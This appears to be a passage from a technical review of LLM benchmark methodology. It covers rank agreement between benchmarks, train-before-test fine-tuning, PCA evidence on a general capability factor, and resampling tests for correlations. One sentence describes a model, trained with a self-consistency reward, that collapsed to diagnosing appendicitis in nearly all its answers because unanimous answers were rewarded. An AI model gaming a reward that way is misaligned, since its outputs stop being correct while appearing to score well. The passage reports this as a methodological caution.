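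Perplexity and benchmark rankings had a mean tau of 0.48 when both were measured before fine-tuning, and 0.74 when both were measured after it. For base models, the tau between perplexity before fine-tuning and benchmark scores after it was 0.78. This comparison is more informative because fine-tuning could not have affected the perplexity ranking. It shows that the models' order after fine-tuning was already largely present before it.

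The same comparison gave only 0.51 for models that had also received instruction training. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores but makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

Differences in scale alone could produce a high tau among the base models. The panel runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models trained on more text usually have lower perplexity and learn more from fine-tuning. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models of similar size.

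### Within families and sizes

Agreement also rose within each of the five families large enough to analyse:

| Family | Mean tau before | Mean tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Pythia | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Unequal preparation can't easily explain the largest rise, for Pythia, because all eight Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same collection of text. A more likely explanation is that their scores started near the level of guessing, where benchmarks can barely rank models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K until fine-tuning raised the larger ones above that level. Scores near guessing may also explain part of the overall rise from 0.52 to 0.76, because the panel includes many small models.

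Agreement stayed low among models of the same size:

| Parameters (billions) | Mean tau before | Mean tau after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

At a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks order only 64% of model pairs the same way, even after equal preparation. Some of these groups have as few as five models, so the individual values are rough, but all six are below the full panel's 0.76. This is range restriction again, since size accounts for much of the difference in ability and models within a group are similar in size. Train-before-test therefore helps least when people choose between models of about the same size, which is a common decision.

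The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method. Zhang and colleagues dropped five because more than a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, did not improve on them with fine-tuning. They dropped another because its ranking of the models before fine-tuning ran opposite to those of nearly all the other benchmarks, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. Most of the 24 remaining benchmarks were multiple choice, so the results provide little evidence about long written answers or work with tools.

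### What else fine-tuning may remove

Fine-tuning may also hide real differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compares language models of 16 million parameters, one trained on data held in a single place and others on the same kind of data spread across many separate holders. Their perplexities ranged from 89 for the centrally trained model to 384 for the worst of the others. After fine-tuning, all had similar scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, which the paper calls a masking effect. The effect was weaker when only the last layer of each model was fine-tuned.

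This result and the tau of 0.78 between early perplexity and later scores can both hold, although they seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues' models differ greatly in size, whereas these are equally small. Fine-tuning may preserve large differences in ability but blur smaller ones.

A second difficulty is that fine-tuning can teach the subject as well as the test format. A model that has worked through hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may know more mathematics. If its developer provided that training earlier, the higher score reflects a real skill, and calling it "preparation" understates what the model can do. Giving all models the same fine-tuning lets weaker ones catch up on both subject and format, so it cannot show which had held them back.

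### Alignment with almost no labelled data

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, proposed a version that leaves much less room for teaching. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format.
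2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each, without seeing the correct answers. Training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer.

The second stage can make a model more consistent but doesn't teach it new facts. Without the first stage, one model trained on clinical cases learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because unanimous answers earn the reward whether or not they are right.

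The method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91. It had little effect on the correlation between two benchmarks whose rankings already agreed. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

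Wang and Heckel then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason about mathematics. In published results, those versions led by 27 points on average. When Wang and Heckel applied their method to every model, the lead nearly disappeared. However, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage. This suggests that later training can teach a model more than familiarity with the test.

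The 27-point lead is an imperfect baseline because it comes from other papers' evaluations. In a similar comparison with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the base model's score on MATH500 rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while the fine-tuned version's fell from 50.0 to 46.3. Part of that fall may come from different test settings. Wang and Heckel also limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which could lower the scores of models that reason at length.

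Their other comparison shows how much train-before-test results depend on the training data. They fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points. Their own method uses one labelled example, and changing that example moved the score by less than 1 point. Even an official training set can be a poor match for its test. They observe that MMLU's training set is mostly reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. That mismatch supports Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, because the older models closed the gap even though reading exercises are unlikely to have taught them the knowledge that MMLU tests.

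In one test on GSM8K, evaluation took 32 times as much compute with conventional fine-tuning and 6.6 times as much with the new method. Wang and Heckel warn that the method is poorly suited to code, because the most common program is not reliably correct. They have not tried it on agents.

### Released performance and potential

Scores for a model as released and scores after equal training are useful for different decisions. Released performance matters to someone who needs a model to answer customers this week. If one model follows the required format and another doesn't, that difference is real for this user, even if an afternoon of fine-tuning would remove it. A company choosing a base model to adapt needs to know how well it performs after suitable training. So does an evaluator who worries that someone will fine-tune a model to cause harm.

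*No Second Run* (2026), a report by the Chinese developers SII and Xinxu AI, shows how far rankings before and after fine-tuning can diverge, even among copies of a single model. The developers saved copies of a 30-billion-parameter model during pretraining and gave groups of them the same short fine-tuning. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 among 13 earlier copies, but only 0.44 among ten later ones.

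The lower figure is partly due to the narrow range of the later copies' scores before fine-tuning, which spanned just 1.2 points. The developers also ran each fine-tuning only once and used different benchmarks before and after. But the trend over time is harder to dismiss as noise. Late in pretraining, the scores before fine-tuning stayed around 65, while the scores after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9. Anyone who watched only the scores before fine-tuning might have stopped pretraining too early.

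Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found a similar gap across models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests correlated only weakly with their instruction-trained versions' results on HealthBench, which grades written medical advice. Li and colleagues got better predictions by testing whether each base model assigned a higher probability to a good answer than to a deliberately flawed one. Results on this test correlated at about 0.9 with the instruction-trained versions' results on open-ended tasks.

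However, the instruction-trained versions came from developers who used different training, so their results reflect both the base model's potential and how each was trained. The study shows that multiple-choice scores can be a poor guide to later written work, but it does not test whether the two would agree after equal training.

### Agentic benchmarks and frontier models

There is little direct evidence on the strongest current models. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, many commercial developers do not let outsiders easily fine-tune their models. Many benchmarks also no longer come with training data.

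Training on agentic tasks has nevertheless become extensive. *No Second Run* describes a model whose pretraining included 134 billion tokens of agentic material, mostly records of agents working on software changes. After light fine-tuning, the model had a higher average score on four agentic benchmarks than comparable models with full commercial training. *No Second Run* treats this as a sign of the base model's potential, but it could equally be an effect of training on the test task, because the rival models may have seen much less agentic material.

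The developers also gave several base models of 30 to 35 billion parameters the same fine-tuning, and their own model kept its place, second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This result is useful because these models are larger than those Zhang and colleagues tested, but it isn't conclusive, since the fine-tuning used about 6 billion tokens, which may be too few to even out a difference of up to 134 billion.

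A fair test of agents would have to give every model practice tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, provides 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five separate test tasks set in the same simulated company. *GDPevo* warns that the two sets are hard to match. If the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure, an agent may improve just by reusing a template. If they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement does not show whether the agent can learn.

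## Whether capabilities themselves have separated

Agreement between benchmarks can also fall because models that are strong in one ability are no longer reliably strong in others. Real decoupling is a fall in agreement that would remain if scores were noise-free and the panel of models kept the same range and composition. Researchers usually look for it by analysing a whole table of scores, rather than one pair of benchmarks at a time, and measuring how much of the variation a single general factor explains.

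### Measuring the general factor

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, K. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that has the largest possible variance when the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance among the weighted sums uncorrelated with all earlier components, under the same constraint. A component's variance is called its eigenvalue, and dividing it by K gives the component's share of the total variance.

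With only two benchmarks and a positive correlation r, the first component is proportional to the sum of the two scores and explains a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance. The second is proportional to their difference and explains (1 − r)/2. At r = 0.8, the shares are 90% and 10%. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

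The share therefore mostly restates the average correlation, and a narrow panel, noise or a score ceiling will lower it too. It also depends on the number of benchmarks. A correlation of 0.5 gives a share of 62.5% with four benchmarks but about 52% with 30, so shares from different studies are hard to compare.

If the general factor weakens, a model's overall strength predicts its score on any particular test less well. The share of variance that the first component loses goes to the other components. Noise spreads it across all of them, whereas a second ability on which models differ concentrates it in the second component. A growing second component is therefore better evidence of separation than a shrinking first one, but it isn't conclusive. The second component's share also rises when the panel covers a narrower range of overall strength, because the models still differ as much in their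 specialities.

### A decline between 2023 and 2025

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) is the most direct attempt to follow the general factor over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Most of the scores came from developers' own reports, and more than half of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. Only 22 models have scores on all four of the benchmarks he used to compare periods: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He divided the timeline into four periods according to how developers were building models, and ran a separate PCA for each.

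| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share | Approximate share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 76% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 86% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 76% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 64% |

(The last column converts the mean correlation with the formula used earlier.)

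Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all followed the same approach, training larger models on more data, so scores on every test rose together. Later, some adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input, while others trained models to reason at length, use tools or write code. The last period includes the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1.

The panels have too few models to establish this history. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.43 among four models runs from −0.91 to 0.98. The fall from 0.90 to 0.73 between the two middle periods is smaller than the standard error of the difference for a single pair of benchmarks. Averaging over six pairs reduces that error only somewhat, because all six use the same few models.

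With only four models, the first component can also be large when the benchmarks are unrelated. Across n models, the average squared correlation between two unrelated benchmarks is 1/(n − 1), or a third when n is 4. The first component of four such benchmarks would explain about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% in the last period is therefore no evidence of a general factor, but with so few models it doesn't rule out a strong one.

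Krakauer acknowledges the problem of sample size and reports permutation tests in an appendix. The tests use parallel analysis, which shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to destroy any relation between benchmarks. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of those from the shuffled tables. In all seven analyses, including those of the two middle periods, the first component passes and the second fails. The second comes closest in a set of six benchmarks with nine models, where its eigenvalue is 1.49 and the threshold is 1.92. The last period has too few models for the test, so Krakauer calls its apparent second factor a descriptive observation.

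These tests show that a general factor existed in both middle periods, but they don't compare its strength between the periods, which would be necessary to establish a decline. They also don't rule out a second factor. With seven models and four benchmarks, a second component passes only if its eigenvalue is above 1.51 (38% of the variance), so the test would miss a moderate one.

Krakauer's second eigenvalue for the last period, 1.88, also seems too high. Four standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 4. The first component accounts for 64% of this, or 2.56, which leaves 1.44 for all the other components combined. In the middle periods, the second eigenvalues in the main text are larger than those in the appendix by a factor of about n/(n − 1). Dividing 1.88 by the same factor would reduce it to 1.41.

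Even if rank agreement really fell between the middle periods, capabilities may not have decoupled. General progress could explain the fall, although Krakauer argues that it can't because models within a period are only months apart. The period that began in March 2023 lasted 13 months and the one that began in April 2024 lasted six, so scores may have been more spread out in the earlier one. The earlier period also includes Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models with scores on GPQA Diamond and the other four benchmarks. If the spread of scores shrinks by about half, a correlation of 0.90 drops to 0.73 by the range restriction formula. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so ceiling effects may have compressed scores on the easier tests. Anyone with the table of scores could check both explanations.

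### Pooled and detrended scores

Krakauer also ran the four-benchmark analysis on a growing panel, adding the 22 models one at a time in order of release. The first component's share stays above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. The second component's share grows only from 3.1% to 3.9%. A change-point test finds a change in early 2024, with a p-value of 0.004. This is weak evidence because, as Krakauer warns, successive panels share all but one of their models and the test can't distinguish a change in structure from the general trend over time.

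The steady share in the growing panel is consistent with the fall within periods, because easy comparisons between old and new models keep the share high. The growing panel could therefore hide a recent separation of capabilities, but the individual periods are too small to establish one.

On five benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance across all 19 models. Krakauer notes that it typically explains 40% to 60% in tests of human mental abilities, but the comparison is misleading because the AI models differ so much in age. He therefore also detrended the scores by fitting a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and keeping the residuals, which measure how far each model is above or below the typical score for its date. Release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, with the other three benchmarks in between.

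In a PCA of the residuals, the first component explains 77% of the variance on the five benchmarks, down from 90%, and 81% on the four, down from 93%. The second component again fails the permutation test. Every pair of benchmarks still correlates positively, with a mean correlation of 0.71 on the five, so a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its date tends to be unusually good at science and programming too. After conversion, the five benchmarks rank about 75% of model pairs in the same order with detrended scores, compared with 84% with raw scores.

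The detrended result is good evidence that a general factor exists among models of similar age, but it does not show whether that factor is weakening. The seven models from April to September 2024 match the detrended figure of 77% on the five benchmarks, which Krakauer takes to mean that the field has reached the weaker coherence of that period. But the detrended figure combines models from several periods, including the one in which the factor was strongest, so it cannot describe the latest models in particular. Progress is also not perfectly linear, and any curvature that remains after a straight-line trend is removed will tend to raise the correlations.

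A related figure in the paper seems to be out of date. Krakauer measures the effective number of dimensions by

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues),

which is 1 if a single component explains everything and K if all components are equal. He reports that it rose from 1.3 to 1.9 on the five benchmarks as reasoning models arrived. Yet the eigenvalues for the full panel of 19 give 1.23, which is also the value in his discussion. The 1.9 may come from an earlier, smaller version of the data.

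### What remains after the first component

Removing the first component from the scores shows which benchmarks still correlate among models of equal overall strength. In Krakauer's 19 models, the remaining correlation is 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and their mean is −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative values as trade-offs, in which gains on one kind of task come at the expense of another.

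The method itself produces most of the negative correlations. Once the first component is removed, a model that does better than expected on some benchmarks must do worse than expected on others. With K benchmarks of about equal weight, the remaining correlations average roughly −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. A mean of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of a trade-off.

The two positive pairs are more informative, but difficulty could explain them, since GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond. As models improve, scores on an easy test rise early and then level off, while scores on a hard test rise later. Because PCA assumes linear relationships, this difference in timing can produce a second component even if all the tests measure the same ability.

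*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* reports a similar result from scoring 14 models on 950 metrics in a narrow task setting. The first component explains 80% of the variance and the second explains 5%. The second component separates criteria on which scores level off from those on which they keep rising. The paper concludes that the variance outside the first component does not amount to a second capability dimension.

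Krakauer attaches most importance to a change in the weights of the first component. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the growing five-benchmark panel rotates the component by 6.4 degrees, compared with 1 to 3 degrees at most other steps. He sees this as a change in what general ability consists of. However, two directions 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so the old and new weights would rank models almost identically. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the full panel rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that the rotation mostly reflects one unusual model.

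### The case that specialisation has begun

Larger tables provide better evidence that developers' models differ in kind as well as in strength. Epoch AI ran a PCA on the data behind its capabilities index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half of the variance and has positive weights on all the benchmarks Epoch AI lists for it. The second is borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise.

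The second component has large positive weights on agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and OSWorld, where models operate a computer. Its weights are negative on two visual benchmarks and on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI models. The method may exaggerate this pattern, because Epoch AI filled each gap in the table with an estimate from the five nearest neighbours, and a Claude model's neighbours would probably often be other Claude models.

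Differences between developers also appear in the errors of the statistical model behind the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how steeply its scores rise with capability. If the equation held exactly with a positive α for every benchmark, all benchmarks would rank the models identically, apart from ties. It fits well on average, explaining 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse, while on GeoBench, a benchmark with images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this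 weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

A third table gives a similar result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the lowest error. The second factor has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other. Four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models.

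The two second components agree despite different methods, which is suggestive, but the evidence is not fully independent because Zeng and Papailiopoulos took some scores from Epoch AI. Their second factor may also partly reflect age, since the mathematics end includes contests from 2026 that many of the older models have never taken, whereas most of the benchmarks at the coding end are older. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also mention unequal preparation for the tests as a possible explanation.

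Correlations within and across companies are consistent with the same interpretation. In Amin's panel of 34 models, the correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond is 0.72 (approximate 95% interval 0.51 to 0.85), and it falls to 0.65 among the 23 models with the best-matched data. Within each company that has at least four models, it is above 0.87. One would expect this if companies put different emphasis on coding and science but each improved at both. But the panels within companies have at most about ten models, and progress over time could account for much of the higher correlation. The overall correlation also rests mostly on self-reported scores.

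Whether specialisation can go much further depends on why a general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer can only raise everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Both worlds would produce the same general factor today, but if a developer neglected one kind of task, its models would fall behind on that task only in the contingent world. Epoch AI considers the Claude component slight evidence for the contingent world, and it considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data stronger evidence.

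Differences between companies show that models are specialised, but not that they have become more specialised over time. The two highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's second component are the October and June 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude Opus 4, from 2025, is fifth. The profile was therefore at least as marked in the 2024 models as in the later Claude models on the list.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence of change over time. To measure how AI prices have moved at constant quality, Zhu placed 782 models on one capability scale, using ten anchor benchmarks to connect older models with newer ones. He then tested whether models with the same overall capability but different release years scored differently on an anchor. Six of the nine anchors he could test showed such differences, even after he allowed for ceiling effects.

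Zhu suggests that leaked test questions could cause this, but a gradual change in the skills that developers emphasise could too. The overall ranking barely changed when Zhu rebuilt the scale without the six anchors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. The distances between models changed much more. The estimated price of an extra unit of capability fell by about half in the calculation that took the capability estimates at face value.

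### The case that one factor still dominates

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the largest recent analysis among these, took scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance and was strongly related to every benchmark. With 156 models, such a test can detect a much smaller second factor than Krakauer's tests could. The usual warning about panels of models with a wide range of strengths still applies.

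Earlier studies found different numbers of factors, with no trend towards more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024), who studied 591 models, found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. That factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so it partly reflects model size.

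*One Capability or Many?* also cites a 2026 analysis that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The analysis relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Random scores in a table of that size would produce more than a dozen such components, so finding eight factors is weak evidence of eight capabilities.

If new models had broken the old pattern, predictions of their scores based on earlier models should fail. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this with their predictor, BenchPress, on 27 models released after DeepSeek R1, the latest being GPT-5.1. For each model, they trained BenchPress only on earlier models, gave it a few of the new model's scores and had it predict the rest.

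| Scores revealed | Median error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 4.83 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.0% |

The bottom row understates the predictor's error because it counts the revealed scores as predictions with no error. The average model in the table has 31 scores, so if ten of them count as perfect, the median error over all 31 is only about the 28th percentile of the errors on the hidden scores. In a separate experiment that measured error only on hidden scores, with half of each model's scores known, the median error was 4.6 points.

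Errors of around 5 points are small next to the differences between weak and strong models, so the older relations between benchmarks clearly still held for these releases. They are too large, however, for ranking models of similar strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used predicted scores to compare pairs of models on the same benchmark, they got 92.1% of pairs right if the true gap was at least five points, but 83.8% over all pairs. Together these figures imply only about 56% for pairs with smaller gaps, barely better than guessing. (This is a rough calculation, because both percentages are medians across benchmarks.)

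Zhu's anchors also agree well with each other. Their median Spearman correlation is 0.809, which corresponds to two benchmarks ranking about 81 in 100 pairs of models in the same order. The low correlations are all between GSM8K and older knowledge tests, and Zhu thinks GSM8K may partly measure something different. He chose benchmarks that had scores from both before and after July 2024 and still separated the newer models. The long time span raises the correlations, and requiring separation excludes saturated tests that would have lowered them.

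Zhu leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several. Too few models have taken the same benchmarks for him to run a factor analysis on what the single scale leaves unexplained. His other results suggest that one scale doesn't cover everything. When he estimated ability separately for each of five benchmarks, using their individual questions, the median rank correlation with the overall scale was 0.728, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.098.

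When Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same training, the first component explained more of the variation in scores. Differences in training may therefore also make capabilities look more separate than they are.

Benchmarks can often disagree about which of two similar models is better even when one factor explains most of the variance in their scores. In Krakauer's detrended scores, a single component explains 77% of the variance, yet two typical benchmarks rank about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. A low tau among this year's models is therefore compatible with a general factor that hasn't weakened. Differences between developers probably account for some of these disagreements, but the evidence that those differences have grown comes mainly from Krakauer's very small panels.

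### Models released since mid-2026

Most of this evidence stops well before the latest models. Krakauer's data end in December 2025, Amin's main panel ends in March 2026, and the BenchPress test on new releases stops at GPT-5.1. Zhu's benchmark scores run to August 2026, but his correlations between anchors pool the whole period. Zeng and Papailiopoulos have also updated their table to August 2026. No one seems to have published a correlation matrix limited to models released since mid-2026.

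An index with several axes could show specialisation more directly than a single number. But most models have scores on only a few of the benchmarks, so many different sets of axes fit the available data about equally well, and the analyst has to add assumptions to choose among them.

Epoch AI takes a simpler approach, with separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. The separate versions can therefore show that a particular model is relatively strong in one field, but not that one field has progressed faster than another, because Epoch AI scales each version to the same level as the general index.

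## How to tell decoupling from an artefact

Each possible cause of a fall in tau predicts a different result when an evaluator changes one thing at a time. These steps, taken in order, separate many of them:

1. Hold the benchmark versions and test settings fixed.
2. Compare panels of the same size, range of ability and span of release dates.
3. Put an interval on the change in tau by resampling both models and items.
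4. Compare tau with the self-agreement ceiling.
5. Repeat the comparison on harder or unsaturated items.
6. Check whether the disagreements follow a pattern by developer, training method or task type.
7. Test that pattern on models released later.

The order of the steps matters because a problem at an early step can cause false results at a later one. For instance, if one developer's models ran with reasoning switched off, the disagreements will vary by developer for a reason unrelated to ability.

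### Matching the tests and the panels

Test settings alone can change how a model's scores on two benchmarks compare. Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's GPQA Diamond score from its SWE-bench Verified score, and measured how far each model lies above or below it. Running one model with the same weights but a different level of computing power shifted its position relative to the line by 7.8 points, which is more than the gap between many frontier models.

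*One Capability or Many?* holds its data fixed by taking its main scores from a single copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, saved on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard's operator runs every model with the same software. A published hash, a short code computed from the file, lets anyone check that they have the same copy. Each of the 548 rows is a configuration, so one model can appear at several reasoning settings. An evaluator should count such near-copies once, because a panel of ten rows that includes four settings of the same model has only seven models.

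To match the panels, the evaluator can drop models from the older one until its release dates and spread of scores resemble those of the newer one. Matching the spread on the trusted benchmark is safer than matching it on the proxy, because a ceiling on the proxy shrinks the proxy's spread, and matching on that would hide the ceiling's effect. If too few models remain, the evaluator can instead use the range-restriction formula to calculate the tau to expect from the narrower panel.

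Two other checks avoid correlations. One is to fit a line to the older models' scores and see how far the newer models lie from it. A narrower range of proxy scores would not by itself move the newer models off the line. The other is to group pairs of models into bands by their gap on the trusted benchmark, such as 5 to 10 points, and compare the share of pairs in each band that the proxy orders correctly. A narrower panel has more close pairs, but the proxy should do about as well within each band as before. If it does worse, the narrower range isn't the whole explanation.

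### How little a small panel can prove

Even when two benchmarks are unrelated, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for 10 models and 0.13 for 30. For a positive tau, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the constants for a standard approximation, the Fisher transformation:

z = arctanh(tau), with standard error √(0.437 / (n − 4)).

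A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and tanh converts its endpoints back to values of tau. If two panels are the same size and share no models, the standard error of the change in z between them is √2 times that of a single panel.

| Models in each panel | Standard deviation of tau, no association | 95% interval around a tau of 0.71 | Later tau needed for a significant fall from 0.71 |
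|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.34 to 0.89 | 0.14 or lower |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.51 to 0.84 | 0.40 or lower |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 0.48 or lower |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.55 or lower |

With ten models in each panel, agreement would have to collapse almost completely for the fall to be significant at the 5% level. With five, the approximation is barely usable, but it gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. *Language Equality has a Price* reports a value of 0.60 for its agreement with LMArena. The interval around that value runs from about −0.5 to 0.96, which easily includes the paper's values for the other three benchmarks.

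### Resampling models and items

Unlike the Fisher transformation, bootstrapping doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. It draws new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each one, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Deutsch and colleagues tested what to resample, using data from text summarisation, where researchers check automatic metrics against human ratings. They split the summarisation systems and the documents in half, calculated a 95% interval for Pearson's coefficient from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They did this 1,000 times for each of three datasets.

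| Method | How often the interval contained the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72% to 87% |
| Resample systems only | 76% to 81% |
| Resample documents only | 58% to 70% |
| Resample both | 82% to 98% |

Deutsch and colleagues expect a 95% confidence interval from one half of the data to contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time, which seems too strict. The other half's correlation also has sampling error, so a correct interval for the underlying correlation would contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both systems and documents gives intervals that are adequate or somewhat cautious, while resampling documents alone still gives intervals that are much too narrow. An evaluator who resamples only a benchmark's questions will therefore be overconfident about how other models would behave.

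Confidence intervals for rank agreement can be very wide. ROUGE-2 is a common metric that counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. On a dataset with 16 systems, the interval for its tau with human ratings was −0.09 to 0.84, so it might order fewer than 10% of the pairs of systems wrongly, or more than half.

For a change in tau, the evaluator draws models from each panel and items from each benchmark, recalculates the scores and both values of tau, and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Some details affect the result:

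- **Repeated models.** In a resample of ten models, about one pair in ten consists of a model and its own copy. Tau-a counts these pairs as ties and would turn a tau of 0.71 into about 0.64, so tau-b is the better choice.
- **Averages of several benchmarks.** If the trusted score is an equal-weight average, items should be drawn separately within each benchmark. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) explains that small benchmarks can contribute a disproportionate share of the noise in such an average, which pooling all the items would conceal.
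- **Extra items.** These help less than one might hope. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored the metrics on every test document, not just those with human ratings. The intervals from resampling both systems and documents narrowed by only 14% and 12% on its two datasets, because the number of systems had not changed.

### Testing the difference itself

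To show that agreement has fallen, an evaluator has to test the difference between the two correlations directly. People often test each correlation against zero instead, and conclude that agreement has been lost if the first is significant and the second isn't. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* gives a counterexample. With 120 observations in each group, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not, although the two are almost equal.

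The right test depends on what the two correlations share. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, a free software package, distinguish three cases, which have close equivalents for benchmarks:

- Two panels have no models in common, such as last year's and this year's.
- One panel has taken two proxies and one trusted benchmark, and the evaluator asks which proxy agrees better.
- One panel has taken two separate pairs of benchmarks, such as the old and new versions of both tests.

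Panels from successive years often share some models, so their taus are not independent. If a third of the models are on both panels with unchanged scores, the correlation between the taus is roughly a third, and treating them as independent makes the interval on the change too wide. The bootstrap accounts for this if it uses each draw of a shared model in both panels. Near-copies from one model family make the interval too narrow, because they make a panel look larger than it is.

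The package's tests are for Pearson's coefficient, but one can adapt them to ranks. *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, replaced each measurement with its rank, used Williams' test to compare the resulting Spearman correlations, and checked the differences with 10,000 paired bootstrap samples. But Williams' test has little power when correlations are moderate. In a simulation with correlations of about 0.6, Deutsch and colleagues found that it almost never detected a real difference between two metrics, while a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two metrics' scores at random, did better.

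For a long series of models, *Testing for Changes in Kendall's Tau* (2012) offers a test that needs no date for the suspected change. It computes

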